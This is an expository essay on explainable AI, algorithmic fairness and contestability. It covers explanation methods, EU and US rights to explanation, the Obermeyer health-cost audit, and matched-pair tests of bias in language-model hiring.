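People change their judgements of fairness when they see an explanation. In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) asked 160 online workers to rate the fairness of predictions about whether defendants would reoffend. Some saw predictions from a model that used race in a biased way, and others saw predictions from one trained on data that the researchers had processed to reduce the bias. Each participant rated predictions for six defendants and saw one of four kinds of explanation.

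Two kinds of explanation were global, giving either the weight of each feature or statistics about the training data. The other two were local. One was counterfactual, stating for example that the prediction would have been different if the defendant had been white, and the other compared the case with similar past cases. Participants rated the biased model as less fair. They also gave lower ratings to cases where changing the defendant's race would have reversed the prediction, and these cases stood out more with local explanations than with global ones. Some of the differences between kinds of explanation were only marginally significant.

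Counterfactual explanations exposed the use of race most clearly, but only to participants who already thought using race was unfair. About a third considered it fair or were neutral, and they did not rate the biased model as less fair. Global explanations made predictions seem fairer to people who already trusted machine learning. Participants applied their own standards of fairness to the facts in the explanation, so they could agree about how the model worked and still disagree about whether it was fair.

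The experiment was also easier than a real audit in two ways. First, race was an input, so the explanation could name it. If the model had used a proxy, such as length of residence, the counterfactual might have mentioned only the proxy. Second, the researchers made sure that each participant saw two cases that depended on race, although only 23 of the roughly 1,000 test cases did. A reviewer reading cases at random would find one in about every 44.

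### Explanation methods built for fairness

Supporters of explainable AI can point to cases where explanations helped to find bias. *Explainable AI is Responsible AI* (2023) describes a study of models that predicted reoffending by juveniles. Using LIME, the researchers found that the models relied largely on static variables, which a young person cannot change, and then tried ways of reducing the bias. The explanations suggested a specific possible cause to investigate, which a measured gap between groups does not do by itself.

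Begley and colleagues go further and explain the gap itself. They use the Shapley formula but change the quantity it divides. For any set of features *S*, let

*v*(*S*) = average output for group A − average output for group B

with the features outside *S* filled in from the background, as in SHAP. With no features in *S*, both averages are the same and *v* is zero. With all of them, *v* is the full gap between the groups. The attributions therefore add up to the gap, and each one is a feature's share of it.

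For the first bank, this method gives 20 points to residence and zero to income, because the two groups have equal incomes. For the second bank, it gives zero to both. The method can distinguish the banks because, unlike ordinary SHAP, it uses each applicant's group membership.

This is an advance, because a developer can hide one feature's contribution to the gap by making the model rely on proxies, but cannot reduce the total without narrowing the gap. Anyone with the decisions and the group labels can calculate the total without an explanation method. The method adds a breakdown, which can help a developer decide what to change. In the income model, marital status contributed more to accuracy than any other feature but was also a major contributor to the gap, so the developer still has to judge whether the model should use it.

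Narrowing the gap need not reduce accuracy much. With one existing training method, the income model was right 84.7% of the time when the gap was 10 points and 83.3% when it was 2 points.

Jain, Reddy and Ghosh (2020), in *Biased Models Have Biased Explanations*, propose a more direct check, which treats a model as having equal approval rates if the SHAP values for the protected trait are close to zero. In their test on COMPAS, the average size of the attribution for race was 0.05, compared with 0.01 when they shuffled race at random among the defendants. Being white pushed the prediction towards low risk, and being Black towards high risk.

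A large attribution for race is a good reason to investigate a model that takes race as an input. But a small attribution does not establish equal approval rates. In the retrained income model, the attribution for sex was zero, yet approval rates for men and women differed by 18 points. Jain and colleagues lacked access to COMPAS, so they trained a model to imitate its scores. The imitation may use race even if COMPAS does not, and the same is true of ProPublica's analysis.

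Jain and colleagues' second proposal uses explanations to help correct a gap between groups once someone has found it. Some existing methods equalise results by changing the decisions for randomly chosen people in the advantaged group. Jain and colleagues would instead choose the people for whom the protected trait contributes most to the score. If two applicants both score 0.9, but race contributes 0.3 to one score and 0.1 to the other, they would lower the first score. This seems less arbitrary than choosing at random, although the contributions SHAP calculates still depend on the comparison group.

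### Equal results from unequal reasoning

Explanations can sometimes reveal unfairness that group fairness measures miss. Suppose that in each of two groups, A and B, half the members have a high income and half have a long residence. A bank could approve members of group A for high income and members of group B for long residence. It would approve 50% of each group, but it would reject a high earner with a short residence in group B and approve the same person in group A. Explanations of a few decisions from each group would show that the bank used different criteria for each.

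This is a question of procedural fairness, which concerns how a decision is made as well as what is decided. In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of more than 300 publications, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) argue that a model can pass every standard test of its outcomes and still reach those outcomes unfairly. They imagine two loan applicants who are identical except for their group. The model approves both, but it counts debt more heavily against one and income more heavily in favour of the other.

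The difference could affect other applicants even though it doesn't change the decision for these two. Say the first applicant gets +3 points for income and −2 for debts, the second gets +5 and −1, and the bank approves any total above zero. If both had twice the debts and lost twice as many points for them, the totals would be −1 and +3, and only the second would get the loan. Looking at the reasons can therefore reveal a problem before it appears in the decisions someone has checked.

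Popoola and Sheppard call an explanation system fair if people with the same task-relevant features get the same distribution of explanations, whatever their group. Whether a model passes depends on which features count as relevant. The toy loan model passes if both income and residence are relevant, because two applicants with the same values get the same explanation in either group. It fails if only income is relevant, because high earners in group B get short residence as the reason for rejection three times as often as high earners in group A. Applying the definition therefore requires someone to decide first whether residence is a legitimate consideration.

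The survey also argues that no post hoc method can certify procedural fairness. Records of real applicants do not show what would have happened to a person if they had belonged to another group, because their income, address and much else might also have been different. Working that out requires assumptions about how group membership affects people's lives, and an explanation of the model does not provide those assumptions.

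Hybrid models use readable rules for some people and a black box for the rest, so groups may differ in how often they get a decision that anyone can follow. This kind of procedural unfairness is easy to measure. In *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026) show a hybrid model that predicts reoffending. Its three short rules apply only to people aged 24 or over, and it sends everyone younger to a random forest.

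Tests of four ways of building hybrid models on three datasets showed substantial differences between groups in how often they got readable decisions, mainly when the rules and the black box each handled a sizeable share of the cases. Limiting the permitted difference during training reduced it considerably with little loss of accuracy. In several settings the limit also narrowed gaps in the predictions, but a group can get readable decisions as often as everyone else and still be rejected more often.

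## What an explanation gives someone contesting a decision

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy. The woman, whom the court papers call CK, wanted to know how the company had reached that result. Her case led to the Court of Justice of the European Union's 2025 ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on what people can demand to know about an automated decision.

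### What the court required

Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give CK meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The company appealed, citing trade secrecy. It had already told her a score and said that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that this was not enough. The company told CK nothing new, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had done its duty, so CK went back to court.

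The score Dun & Bradstreet had disclosed showed that CK's credit standing was very good, so it could not explain why the operator had turned her down. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought she needed the mathematical formula and the value it gave her on each factor. The expert also wanted a list of scores the company had calculated with the same formula over the surrounding year, so that CK could check whether it had disclosed the real formula.

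The Court of Justice, by contrast, held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step counts as an explanation, because people cannot readily understand them. The company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data concisely and intelligibly, however complex the calculation is. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. The company must also explain why the favourable score differed from the assessment that led to the refusal.

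Austrian law generally denied people access to information that would reveal a trade secret. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this blanket rule. A company that claims secrecy must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much of it the person may see. The Austrian courts must still decide the dispute itself, according to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

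The ruling interprets the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. When a decision with serious effects is fully automated, the GDPR generally gives people the right to have a human intervene, to give their view and to contest the decision. The Court reasoned that people cannot make full use of these rights unless they understand the reasons for the decision. That is surely true, but understanding the reasons may not be enough to show that the decision is wrong.

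### Other duties to explain

When a credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data, Article 18(8) of the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive also gives borrowers the right to ask the lender for a clear explanation, give their own view, and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. The directive required EU countries to apply these rules through their own laws from 20 November 2026.

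Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* is broader in one respect, because it also covers decisions that people make based on an AI system's output. It entitles a person to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It applies to most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring.

It is unclear whether Article 86 applies in December 2026. The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The European Union's July amendment to the Act, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), does not postpone Article 86 by name, but it postpones until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify these systems as high-risk. Systems already in use by then will mostly stay outside the Act until their makers significantly change the design. A rejected borrower can therefore rely more safely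 on the GDPR or the directive.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the regulation that implements it, a lender may not simply say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The Act doesn't give applicants a general right to have the decision reconsidered, but the Fair Credit Reporting Act lets people dispute errors in the credit reports that lenders rely on. Applicants can therefore challenge wrong data more easily than a wrong prediction.

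### Two uses for the same explanation

Our high earner can use a counterfactual about length of residence to work out how to seek recourse. It is only a starting point for contesting the rejection, since it doesn't show whether the decision was a mistake.

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) argues that one counterfactual will rarely serve both someone seeking recourse and someone alleging discrimination. Recourse requires features that people can change, such as savings or work experience. Someone alleging discrimination needs to know about features that should not have counted, such as race or age, which people mostly cannot change.

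A bank may be glad to help applicants become better borrowers, but it has little reason to help them find the bank's mistakes. Many counterfactuals can be true of the same decision, so the bank can choose one that draws attention to the applicant's shortcomings instead of its own.

### Four ways for a model to be wrong

Freiesleben and colleagues judge decisions by the decision-maker's own standards. A bank, for example, wants to lend to people who will repay. It cannot know who will, so it approves applicants whose chance of repaying is above some cut-off and accepts that some of its decisions will turn out badly. The table shows their four levels of error, with examples that assume a cut-off of 50%.

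| Level | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision does not fit the actual outcome | The bank rejects someone who would have repaid |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision does not fit what the person's features justify | The bank rejects someone whose features give a 90% chance of repaying |
| Somewhere contestability | The decision about some similar person would be wrong | The bank would approve a similar applicant with a 26% chance |
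| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate for some similar person is wrong | The model estimates 80% for a similar applicant whose real chance is 60% |

If high earners with a short residence have a 40% chance of repaying, rejecting them is epistemically correct, but it is still normatively wrong for the four in ten who would have repaid. If their chance is 90%, every such rejection is epistemically wrong.

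Only the top two levels give an applicant grounds for reversing a decision. The bottom two concern mistakes about other people, which almost every model makes.

### Why explanations point only to the neighbourhood

Even an absurd explanation does not prove that a rejected applicant deserved the loan. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on the German credit data and found that it rejected an applicant who had asked for 1,344 marks but would have approved the same person for a larger loan of 1,382 marks. The tree was a poor model, with an accuracy of 68% on data where approving everyone would be right 70% of the time.

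They show why with an artificial model that has one feature, *x*, equal to a person's true chance of repaying. The model's estimate is 2*x* when *x* is below 0.5 and 2 − 2*x* otherwise. An applicant at 0.20 gets an estimate of 0.40 and is rejected, while a similar applicant at 0.26 gets 0.52 and is approved. The first applicant can fairly complain that they should have been treated alike. But neither is likely to repay, so the mistake was approving the second.

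Freiesleben and colleagues call this kind of evidence very weak, which seems too harsh. If both people should get the same decision but got different ones, exactly one decision is wrong, and that is a good reason to review both. But it is hard to establish that they should get the same decision. Any cut-off separates some people who are nearly identical, sometimes for a good reason. A lender may refuse a 17-year-old and accept an 18-year-old because only the adult can legally take out the loan.

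LIME, which describes a model's local behaviour with a simple formula, can reveal a feature that pushes the score the wrong way. In the artificial model, someone whose *x* is 0.60 gets an estimate of 0.80, and LIME would correctly show that raising *x* lowers the estimate. The estimate should rise instead, because a higher *x* means a better borrower. Yet the model correctly approves everyone whose *x* is between 0.50 and 0.70, even though its estimates there are wrong.

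A third method, Anchors, looks for conditions that almost guarantee the model's decision for similar people. For the rejected high earner, the anchor is short residence, because the loan model rejects everyone who has it. The applicant might reply that a high income is enough to justify a loan. Freiesleben and colleagues say that this conflict, too, shows only that the model is wrong about someone similar to the applicant, but their counterexample uses a person whom the human rule does not cover. If a high income really is sufficient, the applicant's own rejection is wrong, and the applicant could work that out without the anchor. The anchor helps to identify what the bank relied on, but the applicant still has the harder task of showing that the rule about income is correct.

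### When equally good models disagree

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that could justify reversing a decision. One is predictive multiplicity, in which equally good models make conflicting predictions about the same person.

Suppose the bank trains its model 100 times and varies only arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that the training algorithm uses. Sixty of the models reject the high earner and 40 approve. Whichever decision the applicant's features justify, at least 40 of the models are wrong. In general, the chance that a randomly chosen model is wrong about a person is at least

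min(share of models that approve, share of models that reject)

The bank cannot justify the rejection just by citing its model's good record, because another model with an equally good record would have approved the loan. But the split between the models does not mean that the rejection has at least a 40% chance of being wrong. That figure describes the training process before anyone knows which model it will produce. If the applicant's features justify rejection, the 40 approving models are mistaken and this rejection is correct.

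Models tend to disagree about borderline applicants, and a bank with limited money has to turn some of them down. Having a person review these cases therefore seems more sensible than approving them automatically. All 100 models may also agree on a wrong decision, for example if old records make short residence look riskier than it now is.

The bank also controls the experiment, and could train only models that are likely to agree with its decision. Freiesleben and colleagues want the bank to draw the models at random from plausible, high-performing ones, without regard to the applicant's details. This would make the evidence more trustworthy, but someone other than the bank would have to check that it followed the procedure.

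### Wrong data and missing facts

Wrong data about a person is the most straightforward ground for reversing a decision. Suppose the bank's file says the high earner moved last year, but the move was six years ago. If the applicant can prove this and the model approves the application with the correct date, the bank should reverse its decision, because it could refuse only by doubting its own model. The error must have affected the outcome, so correcting the date would not help a low earner, whom the model rejects however long they have lived at their address.

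A counterfactual can expose such an error by chance. Huang and Grote imagine Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because its records overstate her debts relative to her income. If the bank says it would have approved her if her debt-to-income ratio had been below a certain figure, she can calculate that her true ratio is already lower. If the bank chooses to cite another feature instead, she learns nothing about the mistake.

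Showing people their records is simpler and more reliable. The Court of Justice of the European Union treats the right to check one's personal data as separate from the right to an explanation, so people can demand both. Freiesleben and colleagues also propose letting applicants run the model on a limited number of alternative inputs to see whether a correction changes the result.

The remaining kind of evidence, which Freiesleben and colleagues call overruling evidence, is relevant facts that the model did not use. The high earner may have moved for a job transfer, and may be able to show ten years of on-time rent payments at earlier addresses. The model may be right in general about people with a high income and a short residence, but wrong about those who also have a perfect rent record.

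Here a counterfactual can help by showing which assumption to attack. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun has a high risk of chronic fatigue, but would not have predicted this if he were not vegan. The link between diet and fatigue makes sense, because vegan diets can be low in iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder in which patients tend to have too much iron. He can use this to argue that the link does not apply to him, if he knows enough medicine to see the connection.

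Freiesleben and colleagues support overruling evidence with a proof that the best possible decisions based on more information produce no more mistakes, on average, than those based on less. The proof counts every mistake equally, which suits a cut-off of 50%. A bank with a cut-off of 80% in effect treats a default as four times as bad as turning away a good borrower, so extra information could increase the number of mistakes it makes, though not their total cost.

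In practice, applicants choose what to submit, so those with a perfect rent record will send it in while those with arrears will not. The proof assumes that the bank has the extra information about everyone. Banks also rarely have a model that can assess a rent book or a letter from an employer, so the applicant has to persuade a person, who may judge such evidence inconsistently.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already give people access to all three kinds of evidence. Their case is strongest for personal data, which people have an explicit right to see. The right to express a point of view fits overruling evidence quite well, although it does not guarantee that the bank will change its decision. Their argument for predictive multiplicity is weaker because it relies on a passage in the GDPR's preamble about minimising errors, and the Court did not mention rival models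 in its CK ruling.

### Discrimination and the right question

Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave aside decisions that are accurate but unjust. Counterfactuals can be more useful for contesting these decisions. Huang and Grote point out that "if you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" may be enough to challenge a decision, because race should not have counted. The applicant does not have to prove that they would have been good at the job.

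Other cases need more than a counterfactual. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, challenged the use of personality tests that had kept him out of low-skilled jobs. He needed to know that a better test result would have got him an interview, but he also had to show that his disorder had affected the result and was irrelevant to the work. He had reports from earlier jobs to support the claim that it was irrelevant.

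The right counterfactual may also be hard to find. A model might still reject a Black woman if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if both were different. Someone who tested each trait separately would miss this. With ten yes-or-no traits, there are 1,023 combinations of changes to try. If the model uses a proxy feature instead of the trait itself, as the toy loan model does, trying them all may reveal nothing.

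Huang and Grote propose letting people choose their own counterfactuals and test several on the model, with help from a caseworker who knows the law and the system. Behm could then have asked about the personality test directly, instead of learning that a doctorate would have helped. This would make it harder for a company to avoid scrutiny by giving a convenient explanation. But anyone who asks enough questions may be able to reconstruct the model or infer private information from it, so the number of questions has to be limited. Caseworkers also cost money, and many people liked counterfactuals partly because they seemed cheap.

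Huang and Grote are more hopeful about explanations than Freiesleben and colleagues, partly because they ask only whether an explanation gives enough information to trigger a review. Freiesleben and colleagues ask whether it gives enough to overturn the decision, so both can be right about the same explanation. For example, an explanation that a slightly larger loan request would have been approved should make a bank review its decision, but it doesn't show what the bank should then decide.

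### Reasons as something people are owed

One reply to all of this is that institutions owe people reasons even when the reasons don't help them change a decision. The highest courts explain their judgments to the losing side even when no further appeal is possible. Doing so treats the losers as people entitled to an account of what happened to them, and commits the judges to reasons that others can criticise.

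Philosophers disagree about what a right to explanation rests on. According to Huang and Grote, Kate Vredenburgh bases it on informed self-advocacy, the ability to understand a system well enough to pursue one's interests within it. This still depends partly on explanations being useful. Others, including Dishaw, think the right needs a more basic foundation. Respect is one candidate, and it would explain why a refusal without reasons can seem insulting even to someone who accepts that it was correct.

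Critics of the right to an explanation object that it holds algorithms to a higher standard than people. Many employers reject job applicants without saying why, and loan officers may not know what really swayed them. But this could equally be a reason to expect more of employers and loan officers. The objection is strongest where explanations are expensive and the decision is minor. Some would call a €10 phone contract minor, though CK evidently disagreed.

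If institutions owe people reasons out of respect, those reasons have to be true. Dun & Bradstreet gave CK a short, simple account that said her credit was very good, although the operator had turned her down for bad credit. Such an account neither shows her respect nor helps her contest the decision. Even a true and respectful explanation may give a rejected borrower no evidence that the bank was wrong. Some critics would therefore have independent institutions establish that a model is safe, as they do for medicines. Huang and Grote reply that this takes the matter away from the people the model judges.

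## What behavioural testing can establish

Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and they still prescribe lithium to stabilise mood although nobody is sure how it works. Their effect on patients justified using both drugs. Some critics of explainable AI would judge black-box models the same way, by measuring what they do. In *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, Holm (2023) calls this the Validation View and cites the philosopher Alex John London and a 2021 article by Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues among its supporters.

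### The case for judging models like medicines

Ghassemi and colleagues want developers to validate medical AI on as many different populations as possible, and to show that it improves patients' health without disproportionately harming marginalised groups. They think post hoc explanations are useful for developing a system, but not for justifying a single prediction to a doctor. Critics often give the example of a heat map that highlights part of a lung scan. The map doesn't show what in that area affected the model's prediction, so doctors are likely to assume it was whatever they would have looked for.

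Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, call the apparent benefit of such explanations "fool's gold", because people think they understand the black box better when they don't. They want regulators to put more weight on clinical trials, at least for riskier devices. Many doctors know little about the trials behind a drug they prescribe, but they know that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it and that other experts have examined it.

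Medicine also has a long history of convincing explanations that were wrong. For decades surgeons treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as they could, on the theory that this would stop the cancer coming back. Clinical trials eventually showed that less drastic operations worked as well.

Researchers who distrust post hoc explanations do not always favour testing, however. Babic and Cohen, who co-wrote the 2021 article, repeated its "fool's gold" charge in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"* (2023), but they would make interpretable models the default unless there is evidence that an opaque one is more suitable. For decisions such as who gets a donated organ, they would accept some loss of accuracy so that patients can see the real reasons. The 2021 article made a similar exception for rationing dialysis machines.

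Holm objects that validation is not enough when doctor and patient have to decide together. Suppose a well-validated system recommends that a woman with breast cancer have both breasts removed. Her doctor can tell her that the system is usually right, but not why it recommended this treatment over the alternatives. This is a real gap, but an explanation of the model may not fill it. She probably wants to know how women like her fared after each treatment, and that information comes from trial data. An explanation would help if it showed that the system had used false information about her.

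Defenders of post hoc explanations also argue that an approximation can be useful. Holm points out that the ideal gas law is an approximation, yet it helps people understand real gases. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that approximate explanations can make doctors working with AI more accurate. Researchers can test that claim. In the pooled studies of other tasks, the average gain from adding explanations was small.

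### What a drug trial controls for

In a randomised trial, researchers assign patients at random to receive the drug or not. The two groups are then alike on average in age, severity of illness and all other traits, including those nobody recorded. If the treated group does better, the cause is either the drug or luck, and a large enough trial makes luck an unlikely explanation. Placebos keep patients' expectations from distorting the result, and choosing the main outcome in advance stops researchers from picking whichever one looks best.

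Testing a model on old records has none of these protections. It measures how well the model's outputs match what happened, not whether patients do better when doctors see those outputs. *Beyond Explainability* (Hackstadt, 2026) describes a sepsis model, sold by the medical-records company Epic, that relied on signs that the doctor already suspected sepsis, such as an order for a diagnostic test. A model like that can look accurate on old records while giving doctors little new information. A 2021 investigation also found that Epic's model performed worse than the company had claimed and tired staff with false alarms.

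A prospective trial would expose this. A hospital could randomly assign some wards to use the model and others to work without it, then compare how many patients die. Even if it could randomise individual patients, it would need about 3,200 in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 10% to 8%. Randomising whole wards would require more patients, because those on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes.

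The comparison with drugs is weaker after the trial ends. A tablet contains the same molecule in every hospital, but a model may perform differently where staff keep records differently or use another scanner, and its developer may update it. As Babic and colleagues point out, a model's benefit also depends on how doctors respond to it. A trial therefore has to test the model together with its intended users.

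Most medical AI has not had such a trial. Babic and colleagues reported in 2021 that the FDA had cleared most AI devices as substantially equivalent to ones already on sale, usually without clinical trials. According to Hackstadt, the FDA exempted some decision-support tools from regulation in January 2026. The history of aspirin and lithium is a good reason to trust a black box that has passed a proper trial, but not one that has only scored well on old records.

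### The tests and the data they need

Trials are the most demanding kind of behavioural test. An auditor can run most of the others without the developer's cooperation, given the right data.

| Test | What it compares | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome rates by group | Each group's approval rate | Decisions and each person's group |
| Error rates by group | Wrong rejections and wrong approvals in each group | The same, plus what really happened, including to rejected people |
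| Matched-pair test | Outputs for two inputs that differ in one trait | The ability to run the model on invented inputs |
| Directional check | Outputs before and after a change that should push them one way | The same, plus agreement on the right direction |
| Prospective trial | Results with and without the model | New cases, random assignment and follow-up |
| Monitoring | Current inputs, decisions and results against earlier ones | Continuous records, and outcomes as they arrive |

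In *Auditing AI Behavior*, Diakopoulos (2026) treats running a model and observing its outputs as the minimum access an auditor needs. Access to the training data or parameters can help some audits find more. For example, an auditor needs the parameters to find out whether further training would remove a language model's safeguards.

### Counting the bank's decisions

An auditor of the toy loan model draws 200 applicants at random from each group and finds that the bank approved 80 from group A and 40 from group B. The gap is 20 percentage points. Another sample would give a slightly different figure, and the standard error measures how much it would typically vary:

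√(0.4 × 0.6 / 200 + 0.2 × 0.8 / 200) ≈ 0.045

The standard error is about 4.5 points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, so the true gap is probably between 11 and 29 points. With only 20 applicants per group, the standard error would be 14 points, and the auditor could not rule out equal treatment. Detecting smaller gaps requires far larger samples. If approval rates are around 30%, the auditor would need roughly 8,200 people from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point gap.

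Under a long-standing US rule of thumb, a hiring process deserves scrutiny if one group's selection rate is less than four fifths of the highest group's. Group B's rate is half of group A's, well below this threshold, and sampling error is very unlikely to account for the difference.

The four-fifths rule is easy to apply, but it can mislead when samples are small or approval rates are high. A model that approves exactly 10% of each group in the long run would fail the rule more than two thirds of the time in a test with 50 applicants per group, because the expected number of approvals is only five and one group will often get a few more than the other. If a bank approves 98% of one group and 90% of another, the ratio is 0.92, which passes, even though the second group is rejected five times as often.

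For all of these comparisons the auditor has to know each applicant's group, which lenders often do not record.

To measure error rates as well, the bank would have to approve a random selection of the applicants it would normally reject and see whether they repaid. The auditor's sample from group B contains 160 rejected applicants, so approving one in twenty would yield eight loans, far too few to estimate the repayment rate usefully. To estimate it to within ten percentage points, the bank would need about 100 such loans, and therefore about 2,000 rejections from that group at the same approval rate. Some of the loans would default, which would add to the cost of the test.

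### Checking the direction

In a directional check, the auditor changes one feature and sees whether the output moves in the expected direction. For example, a rise in income should never turn an approval into a rejection. This test needs neither group labels nor repayment records. Varying the loan amount would have revealed the fault in the decision tree that rejected an applicant for a loan of 1,344 marks but approved the same applicant for 1,382.

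If the auditor raises the incomes of 1,000 randomly chosen applicants and finds no violations, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in 1,000 such applicants would show one. At any higher rate, the chance of finding none would be below 5%. The result doesn't extend to applicants unlike those in the sample. For a GAM without pairwise terms, the check is unnecessary because anyone can see whether the income curve ever falls.

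Agreeing on the expected direction is the difficult part. Most people would expect more debt to count against an applicant, but someone with no debts may have no record of repaying any. An auditor who tests a mistaken expectation will report a fault that does not exist.

### Monitoring after release

Diane Coyle argues in a Brookings article that holding complex systems accountable will almost always depend on monitoring and evaluating them after the fact. She adds that governments do surprisingly little systematic monitoring of policy outcomes, although there is plenty of guidance on how to do it.

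Coyle's main example is the algorithm that set British school grades when the pandemic cancelled exams. Teachers had predicted and ranked their pupils' results, and the algorithm lowered many thousands of those predictions, especially at state schools in poorer areas. It gave most weight to matching each school's past grades, so it marked down the best pupils at schools that usually did badly. Small classes had too little data for this adjustment and avoided it, which favoured private schools. The government dropped the results after a few days of uproar.

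Testers need to know what a system is for before they can say whether it works. Anyone with the grades could have compared the changes by type of school before release, but the aim of preventing grade inflation was not public. Coyle suggests that statisticians might have warned of the consequences if it had been.

Monitoring can also be slow. If a bank makes 500 loans a month and expects 5% of them to default, chance alone moves the monthly figure by about one point either way. If the true rate rose to 6%, the bank would need about eight months of loans for an 80% chance of noticing, and would also have to wait to see which of those loans defaulted. It can detect some changes sooner by monitoring the model's inputs. If the share of applicants who have lived at their address for only a short time suddenly doubles, the old test results may no longer apply.

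### The algorithm that predicted cost

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known success of behavioural testing. It examined software that US health systems used to find patients who needed extra care. The data included the software's risk scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. Patients above the 97th percentile of risk automatically qualified for a care programme with extra staff and appointments. Those between the 55th and 97th percentiles were referred to their doctors, who considered them for the programme.

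The researchers compared the scores with the patients' medical records. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, more severe diabetes and poorer kidney function than White patients with the same score, so they had to be sicker to get the same help.

The algorithm did not use race as an input. The problem came from the label it was trained to predict, which was the cost of a patient's care over the coming year. Cost seems a reasonable proxy for need because sick people use more care. But the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so accurate predictions of cost underestimated how ill Black patients were. The researchers suggest several possible reasons for the spending gap,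 including difficulty getting to appointments and distrust of doctors.

To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

A new label alone would not have produced the simulation's 46.5% figure, because the simulation used the patients' actual illnesses, which a model has to predict. When the researchers trained new models on the hospital's data, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group for the model that predicted cost and 26.7% for the one that predicted chronic conditions. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, say that replacing cost with a closer measure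 of need would have produced the 46.5% figure, which conflates the simulation's result with that of the new models.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a label that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

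An explanation of the model's predictions would not have shown that Black patients were sicker than other patients with the same score. A SHAP chart would have divided each patient's predicted cost among inputs such as age, diagnoses, medicines and past spending. Somebody might have become suspicious on seeing past spending high on the list. But for a sick Black patient who had received little care, the chart might have shown that low past spending lowered the score. That would be faithful to the model, and a doctor could easily read it as a sign of good health. An interpretable model would have had the same weakness, because every step from the inputs to the predicted cost could be sensible.

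A plain statement that the score predicted spending would have been more useful than either. The researchers knew the label, and they say their unusually full access let them trace the cause of the gap. The outputs and medical records were enough to show that the gap existed.

A poorly chosen behavioural test would also have missed the problem. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, so an auditor who checked the predictions against cost would have found almost nothing wrong. Ragnedda and Ruiu describe the model as "competently predicting the wrong thing". They want auditors to ask who chose the target and what alternatives were considered, because otherwise they can miss that a policy is unequal.

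### Matched pairs in hiring

Matched-pair tests are older than machine learning. Economists send employers fictitious applications that are identical except for the name, and count who gets called back. In one such experiment, with more than 83,000 applications to large US companies, distinctively Black names lowered the contact rate by 2.1 percentage points.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) adapted this design to language models. They took about 6,000 real entry-level job advertisements and invented four pairs of candidates for each. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black one. Fourteen models each judged 24,024 pairs, answering only "yes" or "no" to whether each candidate should get a phone screen.

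Only pairs with two different answers contribute to the gap. GPT-3.5, from 2023, output "yes" for only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and for only the Black-named candidate in 443. The difference of 510 is 2.12% of all pairs. If names made no difference, the two counts should be about equal, and a split this uneven would practically never happen by chance.

Matching makes the test much more precise, because the candidates' qualifications cannot differ by accident. The standard error for GPT-3.5 is about 0.15 points. If half the candidates had received callbacks and the two groups had been unrelated people, it would have been about 0.46 points, and the test would have needed nearly nine times as many applications to be as precise as the matched one.

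| Model | White callback rate minus Black | Male callback rate minus female |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 points | +1.92 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

Every model from 2024 or later either showed no clear racial gap or favoured Black names. The largest gap in favour of Black names was 3.01 points, for Llama-3.1-8B. Most of the newer models also favoured women, and Claude 3 Haiku did so most, by 5.80 points. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training overcorrected the earlier bias. This explanation fits the figures, but the panel contains only one model from 2023, so the evidence for a general reversal between generations is weak.

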